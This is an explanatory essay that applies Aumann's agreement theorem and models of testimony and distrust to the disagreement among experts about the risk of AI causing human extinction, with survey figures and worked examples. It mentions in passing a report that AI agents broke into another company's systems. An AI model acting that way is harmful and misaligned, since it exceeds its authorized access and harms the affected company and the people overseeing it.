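# Whether AI risk experts regard each other as honest truth-seekers, and what follows if they do not

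## The agreement theorem and the expert split over AI risk

The mathematician Robert Aumann published the agreement theorem, a result in probability theory, in 1976. It concerns two people who begin with the same assumptions and then learn different things. If their opinions on some claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end, then the two opinions must be the same. The popular summary is that rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot agree to disagree. Real people do so constantly, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about why.

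Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) risk are an awkward case for the theorem. Some think AI systems will probably escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, while others with much the same training put the chance near zero. Both groups have stated their views publicly for years, and many people in each accuse the other of hype, cult thinking or serving a company's interests. These accusations matter because the theorem applies to people who take each other to be honest and rational. An expert who doubts a colleague's honesty or rationality may have no reason to move towards the colleague's opinion, and may miss whatever the colleague knows.

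### The theorem in words and symbols

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person's prior is the set of credences she holds before seeing some body of evidence, and her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. She gets from one to the other by Bayes' rule, ruling out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same credences given the same information, so they can disagree only because they have learned different things.

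Let Ω be a finite set of possible states of the world and P the prior that Alice and Bob share. Alice's evidence divides the states into cells. She can tell which cell contains the true state, but she cannot tell apart the states within it. A(ω) is her cell when the true state is ω, and B(ω) is Bob's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, gives the example of a stranger who is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One person learns the stranger's sex, and the other learns whether the stranger is old or young. If the stranger is an old woman, the first person's cell contains the two women and the second person's contains the two old people. The first person's credence that the stranger is a woman is then 100%, and the second person's is 50%.

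In general, if E is the set of states in which a claim is true, Alice's posterior for the claim is

P(E ∩ A(ω)) / P(A(ω)),

the share of her cell's probability that falls inside E. Bob's posterior has B(ω) in place of A(ω).

A fact is common knowledge between Alice and Bob if it holds in every state of a set M. To build M, we start with the states that Alice considers possible. We add every state that Bob might consider possible if one of those were the true state, then every state that Alice might consider possible in any of those cases, and continue until the set stops growing. By construction, M is made up of whole cells of Alice's partition, and also of whole cells of Bob's.

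To prove the theorem, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior is p and Bob's is q. Then Alice's posterior is p in each of her cells inside M, so P(E ∩ C) = p · P(C) for each such cell C. Adding these up gives P(E ∩ M) = p · P(M). The same sum over Bob's cells gives P(E ∩ M) = q · P(M). Since P(M) is greater than zero, p = q.

### Two people exchange opinions

Aumann's theorem describes the end state but not how people reach it. In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis supplied a procedure. The two people take turns announcing their current credences, without giving reasons, and each revises after hearing the other.

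A bag holds nine balls, numbered 1 to 9, and someone draws one at random. Alice and Bob consider the claim that its number is 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number lies in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it lies in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Both know what kind of hint the other received. The ball is number 1, so Alice knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and has a credence of 1/3 in the claim, while Bob knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and has a credence of 1/2.

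| Announcement | Numbers it newly excludes | Alice's credence afterwards | Bob's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | None | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Alice's first announcement rules out 7, 8 and 9, because her credence would have been zero with any of those. Bob's reply rules out 5 and 6 for the same reason. Neither of them has changed their credence so far, but Bob learns something when Alice says 1/3 a second time. If the ball were number 4, she would have known that by then and said 1. Bob therefore rules out 4 and lowers his credence to 1/3.

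The procedure always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. A single announcement may give the listener no new information, but, as Aaronson explains, while opinions still differ at least one person's announcement must split a cell somewhere, and a finite set can be split only so many times. The agreed figure need not be close to the truth. Alice and Bob, for example, settle on 1/3 for a claim that is false. People can also agree without pooling everything they know. If each of them sees one of two tossed coins and the claim is that the coins match, both keep saying 1/2 and neither learns the answer, although they could work it out at once by describing their coins.

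Even so, a bare opinion usually carries a good deal of information, because it compresses the evidence behind it. Aaronson shows how much in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), using a result he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. Under the theorem's assumptions, she should expect his new estimate to average 90%. He might land at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but if she could foresee that his evidence would pull the figure down, she should have lowered her own already.

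It follows that neither party can predict the direction of their next disagreement. If Alice's estimate is higher than Bob's today, it is, loosely speaking, as likely as not to be lower than his after their next exchange. In political arguments, by contrast, the more liberal of two friends is still the more liberal one next week. Persistent disagreement in a fixed direction is a sign that the people involved do not meet the theorem's conditions.

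Aaronson found that honest people with a common prior can come close to agreement in a conversation of manageable length, though he had expected otherwise when he began the 2004 paper. For two people to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages is enough, however much each of them knows. To come within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, they would need something like a thousand short messages (the formula leaves out a constant factor). The calculations behind each message are a more serious obstacle, since Aaronson says his method for agents with limited computing power is not yet practical. But he takes the results to shift attention from the difficulty of conversation back to the question of where different priors come from.

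### How far apart AI experts are

The largest recent body of expert estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

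The question that draws the most attention asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds that the lower quartile was 1%. His conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything goes too far, since 72% of the respondents wanted more research on AI safety. They did split almost evenly on the speed of development, with 34% most optimistic about the next five years if progress is faster, 34% if it is slower, and 29% if it continues at the current pace.

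These figures may be skewed, because only one in ten people replied, and those who were worried or irritated may have been more likely to answer. The researchers behind the survey think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Wording also affects the answers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The survey's designers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round. The choice of respondents can matter more than all of these factors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when an adapted version of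 the 2023 question was put to people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard, their median answer before the event was around 50%.

Experts also differ on matters that events can settle. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and scores their forecasts against what happens, according to a *Bloomberg* article relayed by Insider.gr. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025, one quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. By November 2026, Mother Jones was reporting that a mathematician at Anthropic, an AI company, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, with its model Claude. If the proof holds, these forecasts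 can be scored fourteen years early, whereas no such score is available for a forecast of extinction.

Individual experts' estimates differ by more than the quartiles of any survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates that range from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and more than 95% for the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. Such lists combine estimates from different years and with different definitions, some counting only extinction and others any permanent loss of human control. More recently, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about one half, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník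 velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

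LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and LeCun's 0.01% is odds of 1 to 9,999, so even at the low end of his range Hinton's odds are more than 1,100 times LeCun's. Under Bayes' rule, a person's posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If Hinton and LeCun had a common prior and meant the same thing by the question, Hinton's evidence would have to favour catastrophe over a thousand times more strongly than LeCun's. It is hard to think of evidence that only one of them has seen that would account for this. In the AI Impacts survey, the odds at the upper quartile (25%) are 33 times those at the lower quartile (1%), which is still a large difference.

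A pessimist about AI risk is an expert who thinks AI has a substantial probability of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. An optimist thinks the probability is negligible or very small. Yampolskiy and Kokotajlo are clearly pessimists and LeCun is clearly an optimist, but there is no agreed cutoff. The quarter of respondents at 1% or below are optimists on most readings, and the quarter at 25% or above are pessimists. The half in between fit neither word well. Many of them expect AI to do more good than harm but still take the worst case seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those people gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A much smaller poll of 103 researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, had similar results. Playtech's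 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a good long-term effect on humanity, while 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

### Why the split is a puzzle

Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and in the same year put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. In October 2026, according to Alexander, LeCun, who now runs an AI company of his own, was still not worried. Anyone could have predicted in 2023 which of the two would be the more alarmed three years later, and the theorem's conditions forbid exactly that kind of prediction. The dispute has played out in newspapers, on social media and at conferences, so each side's opinion is about as close to common knowledge as opinions on a scientific question get. (Strict common knowledge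 is more than any real audience has, but weaker forms of it support weaker versions of the theorem.)

At least one assumption must therefore be false. Perhaps the experts do not have a common prior because they started with different hunches about how minds or technologies behave, and honest discussion might not remove that difference. Aaronson is uneasy with this explanation. Something caused the priors to differ, and a person who learns that she would hold the opposite view if that cause had been different has some reason to trust her own view less.

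The other candidate is mutual regard, meaning that each side believes the other is sincere, competent and aiming at the truth, and believes that the other thinks the same of it. Bob could drop the 4 only because he took Alice's second "1/3" to be what her evidence implied. Had he suspected her of saying 1/3 for effect, or of having stopped thinking about the balls, he would have learned nothing from the announcement. Suspicion of this kind is easy to find among AI experts. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council of OpenAI, called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He added that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help the leading AI companies to recruit. He explains the opinion by its usefulness and by how the people who hold it think, and on that explanation the opinion is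 little evidence about AI.

The two explanations have different consequences, so in principle one can tell them apart. If only the priors differ, and each side knows roughly where the other started, then a change in one expert's opinion is still evidence for the other, who can work out how strong the new information must have been. A statement by Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, provides a test. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An optimist who regards Christiano as honest and careful should become somewhat more worried on hearing this, even before asking for his reasons, but one who thinks he belongs to a panicking circle or speaks for a company need not change their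 view at all.

The test is hard to interpret in practice because opinions and public events change together. Mother Jones found that some formerly sceptical observers had partly come round by November 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody can say how much of the shift came from the events and how much from the testimony. The test is easier to interpret when the evidence stays private. In the same month, the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the company's own models were helping. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders had the conclusion and the word of people who had seen the data, much as Bob had only Alice's number. One sceptic responded that the report was "missing too much".

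## What kind of regard the theorem needs, and how much

The agreement theorem is about what Alice and Bob believe, but in a real dispute they mostly have to infer each other's beliefs from what they say. The theorem applies to the dispute only if their statements match their beliefs, which requires them to be sincere. If Alice says 90% because a frightening number gets attention, Bob knows what she said, but her credence is not common knowledge, so the theorem does not apply.

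The theorem requires truth-seeking and competence because its proof uses the equation P(E ∩ C) = p · P(C). The equation holds for each of Alice's cells only if her credence p is the fraction of the cell's probability in which the claim E is true. It fails if she believes something because it suits her career, even if she believes it sincerely, or if she makes an innocent mistake in weighing the evidence.

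Common knowledge matters in the last step, which adds up all the cells in M. Some of those cells contain states that Alice has ruled out but that Bob thinks she may still consider possible, and the equation has to hold there too. So Alice must be someone who would reason well in every case the two of them have to consider, not just the actual one.

In the example of the bag with nine balls, Bob could exclude number 4 only by assuming that Alice believes what he tells her. If he thinks she ignores him, he expects her to say 1/3 twice even with number 4, so he learns nothing from her second answer and stays at 1/2 while she stays at 1/3. The disagreement can last even if Alice trusts Bob completely and Bob is sure that she says what she thinks, because he is wrong about what she thinks of him.

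### Honest disagreement and the rational core

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, have a name for the situation that the theorem rules out. People call a disagreement honest, they write, when each side respects the other's ability to judge the matter and believes that the other is saying what he really thinks most likely to be true, after as much thought as he has given it. The definition covers sincerity, truth-seeking and competence, and it concerns what the disputants think of each other. Two honest people who each suspect the other of lying do not have an honest disagreement in this sense. (Later in the paper the two economists also call a disagreement dishonest if the disputants break rules of reasoning that they hold others to, for instance by assuming without evidence that they reason better than other people.)

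Their argument that honest disagreement cannot last under a common prior is Aumann's proof in everyday terms. John and Mary hear a noise and see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They tell each other their estimates of the car's age until the estimates stop changing, with John at X years and Mary at Y. If John forgot everything except that they are both aware of these two estimates, he would no longer know whether he had a clear view of the car or is just good at recognising models. But he would know that he had some good reason to say X, so he would still say X. If Mary forgot just as much, she would still say Y. The forgetful John and Mary would have exactly the same information, so with a common prior they must give the same estimate, and X equals Y.

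If Mary has better eyesight than John, her observation deserves more weight in both their estimates. If they disagree about whose eyes are better, that is another factual question, and they can pool what they know about it.

Cowen and Hanson argue that the result holds under much weaker assumptions. It is enough for John and Mary both to know that his estimate is at least as high as hers, even if neither knows the other's exact number. This is useful for the AI dispute, where many experts give a range or refuse to name a number, because we can know that LeCun's credence is below Hinton's without knowing exactly what it is.

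John and Mary need not be free of bias either. The paper compares a biased person to a corporation with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive who controls its official statements. The chief executive treats employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their biases. Many of the corrections will be wrong, but the statements will be rational, and two companies with such chief executives would not knowingly go on disagreeing. A person has a "rational core" if part of her mind treats the hunches, hopes and loyalties in the rest of it the same way. If John and Mary are mutually aware of having such cores, they should agree about the car.

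If this is right, many common accusations in the AI dispute don't show that the theorem doesn't apply. Owning shares in an AI company is a source of bias, and so is having friends who all fear extinction, but neither shows that an expert fails to correct for it. To argue that the theorem doesn't apply, a critic has to doubt that the expert corrects for bias, or that the expert believes other people do.

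Cowen and Hanson suspect that few people have a rational core that is reliably in charge. If one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker of the kind the theorem describes, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of truth-seekers should have recognised each other and stopped disagreeing, except in special cases. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, apart from some relationships that look like a cult or a fan club. This is weak evidence, because a thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss. Stronger evidence is that academics who accept the theorem still disagree with each other about as much as everyone else does.

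### When rationality is not common knowledge

For Cowen and Hanson, a difference in priors is the one thing that would let honest truth-seekers go on disagreeing, and Aaronson also took his results to point towards priors. The philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objects that this conclusion needs more premises than people notice. Aumann's theorem, as he stated it, mentions only a common prior and common knowledge of the two posteriors. According to Lederman, the proof also assumes common knowledge of four other things:

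- which prior the two people share
- that each of them updates by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it
- that each of them updates only on true information

All four can be true of two people without being common knowledge between them. For each of the four, Lederman gives an example in which the lack of common knowledge is enough to make the theorem's conclusion fail.

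In the example about updating, a number from 1 to 6 comes up, each with equal probability. Arnheim learns whether it lies in 1–3 or 4–6, and Diotima learns whether it lies in 1–2 or 3–6. They consider the claim that the number is 1 or 6. Arnheim always updates correctly. Diotima updates correctly if the number is 1 or 2, but if it is higher, she mistakenly treats 6 as three times as likely as each of 3, 4 and 5.

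| Number | Arnheim's credence | Diotima's credence | Credence that Diotima's evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 to 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Suppose the number is 1. Arnheim and Diotima have the same prior and have both updated it correctly, yet he is at 1/3 and she is at 1/2. Their credences would be the same with any other number, so they are common knowledge, and repeating them changes nothing. If Diotima's competence were also common knowledge, Arnheim could infer from her 1/2 that the number is 1 or 2, since otherwise she would have said 1/4, and he would move to 1/2. But for all he knows, the number is 3 and her 1/2 is a mistake. He stays at 1/3 because he cannot tell that she is rational.

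The doubt can also be one level higher. In another of Lederman's examples, two people, Evens and Odds, share a prior and both know it, but Odds thinks that Evens may be unsure about Odds's prior. Their probabilities stay at 1/2 and 1/3. For any finite number of levels, Lederman can construct a case in which two people know which prior they share, know that they know it, and so on up to that level, and still disagree.

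The assumption that people know what they know fails for anyone with imprecise perception, though it seems harmless. Lederman describes a woman who judges the size of a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 centimetres, so she is not always sure what she has ruled out. She and a man who has not seen the rectangle assign probabilities of 1/2 and 5/8 to the same claim, and these probabilities are common knowledge between them. An expert's sense of where a technology is heading is probably imprecise in much the same way.

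The assumption that people's information is true is the one that most obviously fails in life. In *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Collins describes three possibilities that are equally likely at the start. One person (call her Alice) considers all three open, while another (Bob) has ruled out the third. Alice gives the true possibility a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 1/2. They can keep disagreeing even after sharing these probabilities, because Alice thinks Bob may have been misinformed when he ruled out the third. Neither of them is insincere or careless. Collins concludes that the theorem is correct but has no practical force, since rational people know that other rational people can have false beliefs.

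One reply is that a person cannot be wrong about how things seem to her, so if she counts only that as evidence, she never updates on anything false. Collins answers that nobody has found a good way to infer facts about the world from how things seem. But the reply works better for experts than he allows. An AI researcher can count as evidence the fact that a laboratory reported some result, and give the result itself a probability below 100%. Collins's example depends on Bob being completely certain of something, and careful people may seldom be completely certain of anything in dispute. Lederman notes that Bayesians disagree about how common such certainty is.

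### How much doubt is enough

Arnheim gives a probability of 1/3 to Diotima having blundered, which is a lot of doubt. If the slightest doubt had the same effect, the theorem would be useless to humans, who never have strict common knowledge about each other's minds. Lederman is sceptical that common knowledge matters much in social life. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, he discusses the problem of two generals who will win only if both attack, and who can communicate only by messenger through the enemy camp. Every message needs a confirmation, and the confirmation needs one too, so they never reach common knowledge, and on the usual analysis they never attack. He finds this absurd, and gives the example of a general telling his king that seventeen messages were not quite enough.

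Cowen and Hanson argue that small doubts about another person's reliability should have small effects. Mary's estimate is a weighted average of what she would think if John is reliable and what she would think if he is not. If she gives the second possibility little weight, it cannot change her estimate much.

The game theorists Monderer and Samet (1989) defined this idea precisely in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. To p-believe something is to give it a probability of at least p, where p is a level of confidence unrelated to Alice's posterior p in the proof above. A situation is evident if, whenever it holds, everyone p-believes that it does. A fact is common p-belief if an evident situation holds in which everyone p-believes the fact. When p is 1, this amounts to common knowledge.

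Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reports the original result that two people with a common prior whose credences are common p-belief can differ by at most 2(1 − p). He then proves that they can differ by at most 1 − p and gives an example that reaches this limit, so no tighter bound holds in general. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, point out that the people must still have a common prior and update by Bayes' rule.

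Neeman's proof starts with the set S of states in which Alice p-believes the evident situation, and the set T in which Bob does. Alice's credence in the claim is a everywhere in S, and Bob's is b everywhere in T. At least a share p of the probability of S lies inside T, and vice versa. Let m be the probability of the claim given that the state is in both S and T, which is the same for Alice and Bob because they have a common prior. Then a is a weighted average of m, with weight at least p, and the claim's probability in the rest of S, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So a lies between pm and pm + (1 − p). The same holds for b, so a and b differ by at most 1 − p.

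Neeman's example works for any p, and for p = 0.8 it can use a fair die. Alice learns whether the roll is a 6, and Bob learns whether it is a 1. The claim is that the roll is not a 6. If the roll is 3, Alice is certain of the claim, while Bob gives it 80%, because it is true for four of the five numbers he has left. Each of them gives 80% to the roll being 2, 3, 4 or 5, and any of those rolls would give them the same credences. Their credences are therefore common 0.8-belief, yet they differ by 20 percentage points. If Alice announced her certainty, Bob would also become certain if he believed her, but he would stay at 80% if he thought she would have announced the same thing after a 6.

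In a dispute between experts, p can stand for each side's confidence that the other's stated credence is the one its evidence supports. It is lower if the listener suspects that the speaker exaggerates, believes what suits her, has misjudged the evidence, or distrusts the listener. On this reading, the credences of Arnheim and Diotima are common 2/3-belief. They differ by 1/6, which is within the 1/3 that Neeman's bound would allow.

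Researchers brought together two groups to argue about AI risk, a pessimistic one with a median credence of 20% and an optimistic one with a median of 0.12%. A pessimist and an optimist with those credences are 19.88 percentage points apart. A gap that large is possible only if p is at most about 0.90 under the bound of 2(1 − p), or about 0.80 under Neeman's bound. The table gives the same calculation for some other pairs. The calculation assumes that each pair has a common prior and means the same thing by the question, which is doubtful for the named individuals.

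| Who | Credences | Highest p under 2(1 − p) | Highest p under 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and LeCun | 95% and 0.01% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Upper and lower quartiles of the AI Impacts survey | 25% and 1% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| The two groups | 20% and 0.12% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hinton, at his lowest figure, and LeCun | 10% and 0.01% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Two imaginary experts | 1% and 0.1% | 0.9955 | 0.991 |

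Yudkowsky and LeCun can keep their current estimates only if they have almost no regard for each other's judgement on this question. The bound is weaker further down the table because it limits the difference between two credences, not their ratio. A doubt of one in ten could account for the thousandfold difference between Hinton's odds and LeCun's. The two imaginary experts can have p above 0.99 and still disagree tenfold about the probability of a catastrophe, which would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it. The expert at 1% may agree with her colleague almost entirely. She only has to assign a probability of 0.9% to cases where he has missed something and the catastrophe happens.

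These figures are the minimum doubt that could explain the disagreement. At p = 0.80, the pessimist, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, would have to think catastrophe practically certain whenever the optimist's figure is unsound. If she thinks it only 50% likely in those cases, she has to put the chance that his figure is unsound at about 40%. If she thinks it only 20% likely in those cases, she has to dismiss his figure entirely.

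It also matters who has the doubts. If the pessimist does, a doubt of one in five can be enough. Suppose instead that she has full confidence in the optimist and only he has doubts about her. Then m is 20%, and his credence must be at least 20% multiplied by his confidence in her. To stay at 0.12%, he can give her at most a 0.6% chance of being as reliable as she appears. Unless the pessimist also doubts the optimist, it is hard for him to keep a low credence in a catastrophe while having even a little respect for her.

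Real experts often give ranges, and they misunderstand each other. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that this weakens the theorem only gradually. If it is nearly common knowledge that two credences lie within certain intervals, the widths of the intervals and how near the knowledge is to common limit how far apart the credences can be. Their results also cover communication through a noisy channel. Small differences in priors can have a larger effect. Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, consider people who have a main prior and a series of back-ups for events to which the main one gave no chance. If two people differ even slightly in one of the back-ups, however far down the series, their credences can be completely opposed and still be common knowledge.

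So for credences of 20% and 0.12%, the theorem stops applying once the pessimist's doubt about the optimist reaches somewhere between one in five and two in five, or once the optimist dismisses the pessimist almost completely. Neither is unusual in the AI dispute. The security researcher who attributed the extinction scenarios to a childish style of thinking plainly left little room for them to be well-founded. But if an expert thinks the other side is honest and careful, believes that they think the same of her, and still differs from them by twenty percentage points, she cannot explain the gap by distrust. She has to suppose that their priors differ or that they are answering different questions.

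## How distrust changes what one expert learns from another

Neeman's bound limits how far apart two people can remain, but it doesn't specify how a listener who doubts a speaker should respond to a particular warning. The listener can use Bayes' rule for that, if they can estimate how likely the speaker was to give the warning if it is true, and how likely if it is false. Discounting a statement means giving it less weight because of doubts about the speaker's sincerity, truth-seeking or competence. In the calculation, the listener does this by bringing the two probabilities closer together.

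In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed an influential model of how a listener learns from a source she may not trust. Before hearing anything, she treats whether a claim is true and whether its source is reliable as unrelated questions. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one affirms a claim with the same probability whether the claim is true or false. Each report changes her opinion of both the claim and the source.

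### A sceptic hears a warning

Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance that some AI system is dangerous, and an expert warns her that it is. The expert may be a truth-seeker, who would give the warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Or he may be a captured speaker, whose interests decide what he says and who would give the warning with probability 0.9 either way. Let s be the sceptic's suspicion, meaning her credence that he is captured. For her, the probability of hearing the warning is

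0.8(1 − s) + 0.9s if the danger is real, and

0.2(1 − s) + 0.9s if it is not.

She multiplies her odds on the danger by the ratio of the first figure to the second.

| Suspicion before the warning | Warning's probability if the danger is real | Warning's probability if it is not | Credence in the danger afterwards | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.5% | 81% |
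| 90% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.1% | 98% |

If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is captured, the warning loses about four fifths of its effect. Captured speakers warn so readily that, if there is no danger, most of the warnings the listener might hear come from them.

The warning also makes her more suspicious that the expert is captured. She thinks the danger very unlikely, so she expects an honest expert to warn her only about 21% of the time, against 90% for a captured one. Her suspicion therefore rises from 50% to 81%. A listener who starts with the same suspicion but thinks the danger 50% likely expects an honest expert to warn half the time, so the warning raises that listener's suspicion only to 64%. The sceptic had treated the expert's honesty and the reality of the danger as unrelated, but after the warning, her view of one depends on her view of the other. If she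 later learned that the danger was real, she would lower her suspicion from 81% to 53%.

Now suppose she hears a second expert say that there is no danger. She is 50% suspicious of him too, and assumes that a captured speaker on his side would reassure her with probability 0.9 either way. The two statements cancel out, and her credence returns to 1%. But she now thinks the first expert 82% likely to be captured and the second only 53%. A pessimist who starts at 99% ends up with the same two suspicions the other way round. Both listeners began by treating the experts alike, and neither has learned anything about the danger, yet each now has more trust in the expert who agrees with her. (Philosophers dispute whether she may use her own view of the danger to judge the experts in this way.)

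### What different speakers' statements are worth

People who say "he would say that" may have different kinds of speaker in mind. The next table illustrates how much the differences matter to the sceptic at 1%, who this time knows which kind she is listening to. Its probabilities are invented, like those above.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Her credence after a warning | Her credence after a reassurance |
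|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeker | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Captured, with an interest in alarm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 1% |
| Leans towards alarm | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 0.40 | 0.05 | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| Sincere, but chosen from ten truth-seekers for giving a warning | almost 1 | 0.89 | 1.1% | almost 0% |
| Sincere, but often mistaken | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5% | 0.67% |

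A listener learns nothing from a captured speaker's opinion but may still learn a great deal from his arguments and data, because she can check them without trusting him.

A speaker who leans one way can still respond to the truth. If he leans towards reassurance, his warning is stronger evidence than a truth-seeker's, because he would hardly ever give it without cause. This is why a statement against interest carries extra weight, and it also helps the speaker's reputation. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert is paid to reassure people, and he warns her instead. Her credence in the danger rises to 2.9%, and her suspicion falls to 33%. When she had the same initial suspicion that he was paid to alarm people, the figures after his warning were 1.5% and 81%. In the AI dispute, it is often unclear which statements go against a speaker's interest, since some critics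 think that frightening predictions help AI companies.

Even a completely honest speaker provides little evidence if she was selected for her view. Suppose a conference organiser asks ten truth-seekers, each right 80% of the time, for their opinions and invites one who thinks the danger is real. Even if there is no danger, the organiser will find such a person 89% of the time, so the audience learns almost nothing from her appearance. It would learn far more from hearing all ten opinions. If three of the ten warned of danger and their errors were independent, the combined evidence would favour safety by 256 to 1, although each warning alone favours danger. Employers who hire people who already share their concerns can have the same effect, as can journalists who look for a striking quotation.

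Mistaken speakers are the easiest to learn from in large numbers, if their mistakes are independent. Ten warnings from people like the one in the last row would raise the sceptic's credence to 37%. If all ten people rely on the same faulty assumption, the other nine warnings add nothing to the first. Some people may also be wrong more often than right, and a listener could learn from them by believing the opposite of what they say. A model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows for such speakers, while Bovens and Hartmann's original model does not. To recognise such a speaker, however, a listener needs to compare what the speaker said with what happened.

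Discounting a speaker's testimony implies that he is insincere only if he is captured, and even then he may have convinced himself of what he says. Cowen and Hanson observe that people sometimes accuse their opponents of insincerity but rarely accept that description of themselves. An expert who is sure of her own honesty may take any discount of her testimony as a false accusation of insincerity, when the listener is concerned with how she came to be given a platform.

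### What repetition does

If an expert repeats a warning on the same evidence, the sceptic has no reason to update again. Suppose instead that the expert looks at new evidence each time, and that a truth-seeker would again warn with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The sceptic starts with a credence of 1% in all three cases the table compares. In the last column, the warnings come from different experts, and the sceptic thinks that whether one is captured is independent of whether the others are.

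| Warnings heard | One expert, no suspicion | One expert, 50% suspicion | Her suspicion of that expert | Different experts, 50% suspicion of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 81% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.7% | 95% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 39% | 1.7% | 98% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 91% | 1.5% | 99.4% | 8.2% |
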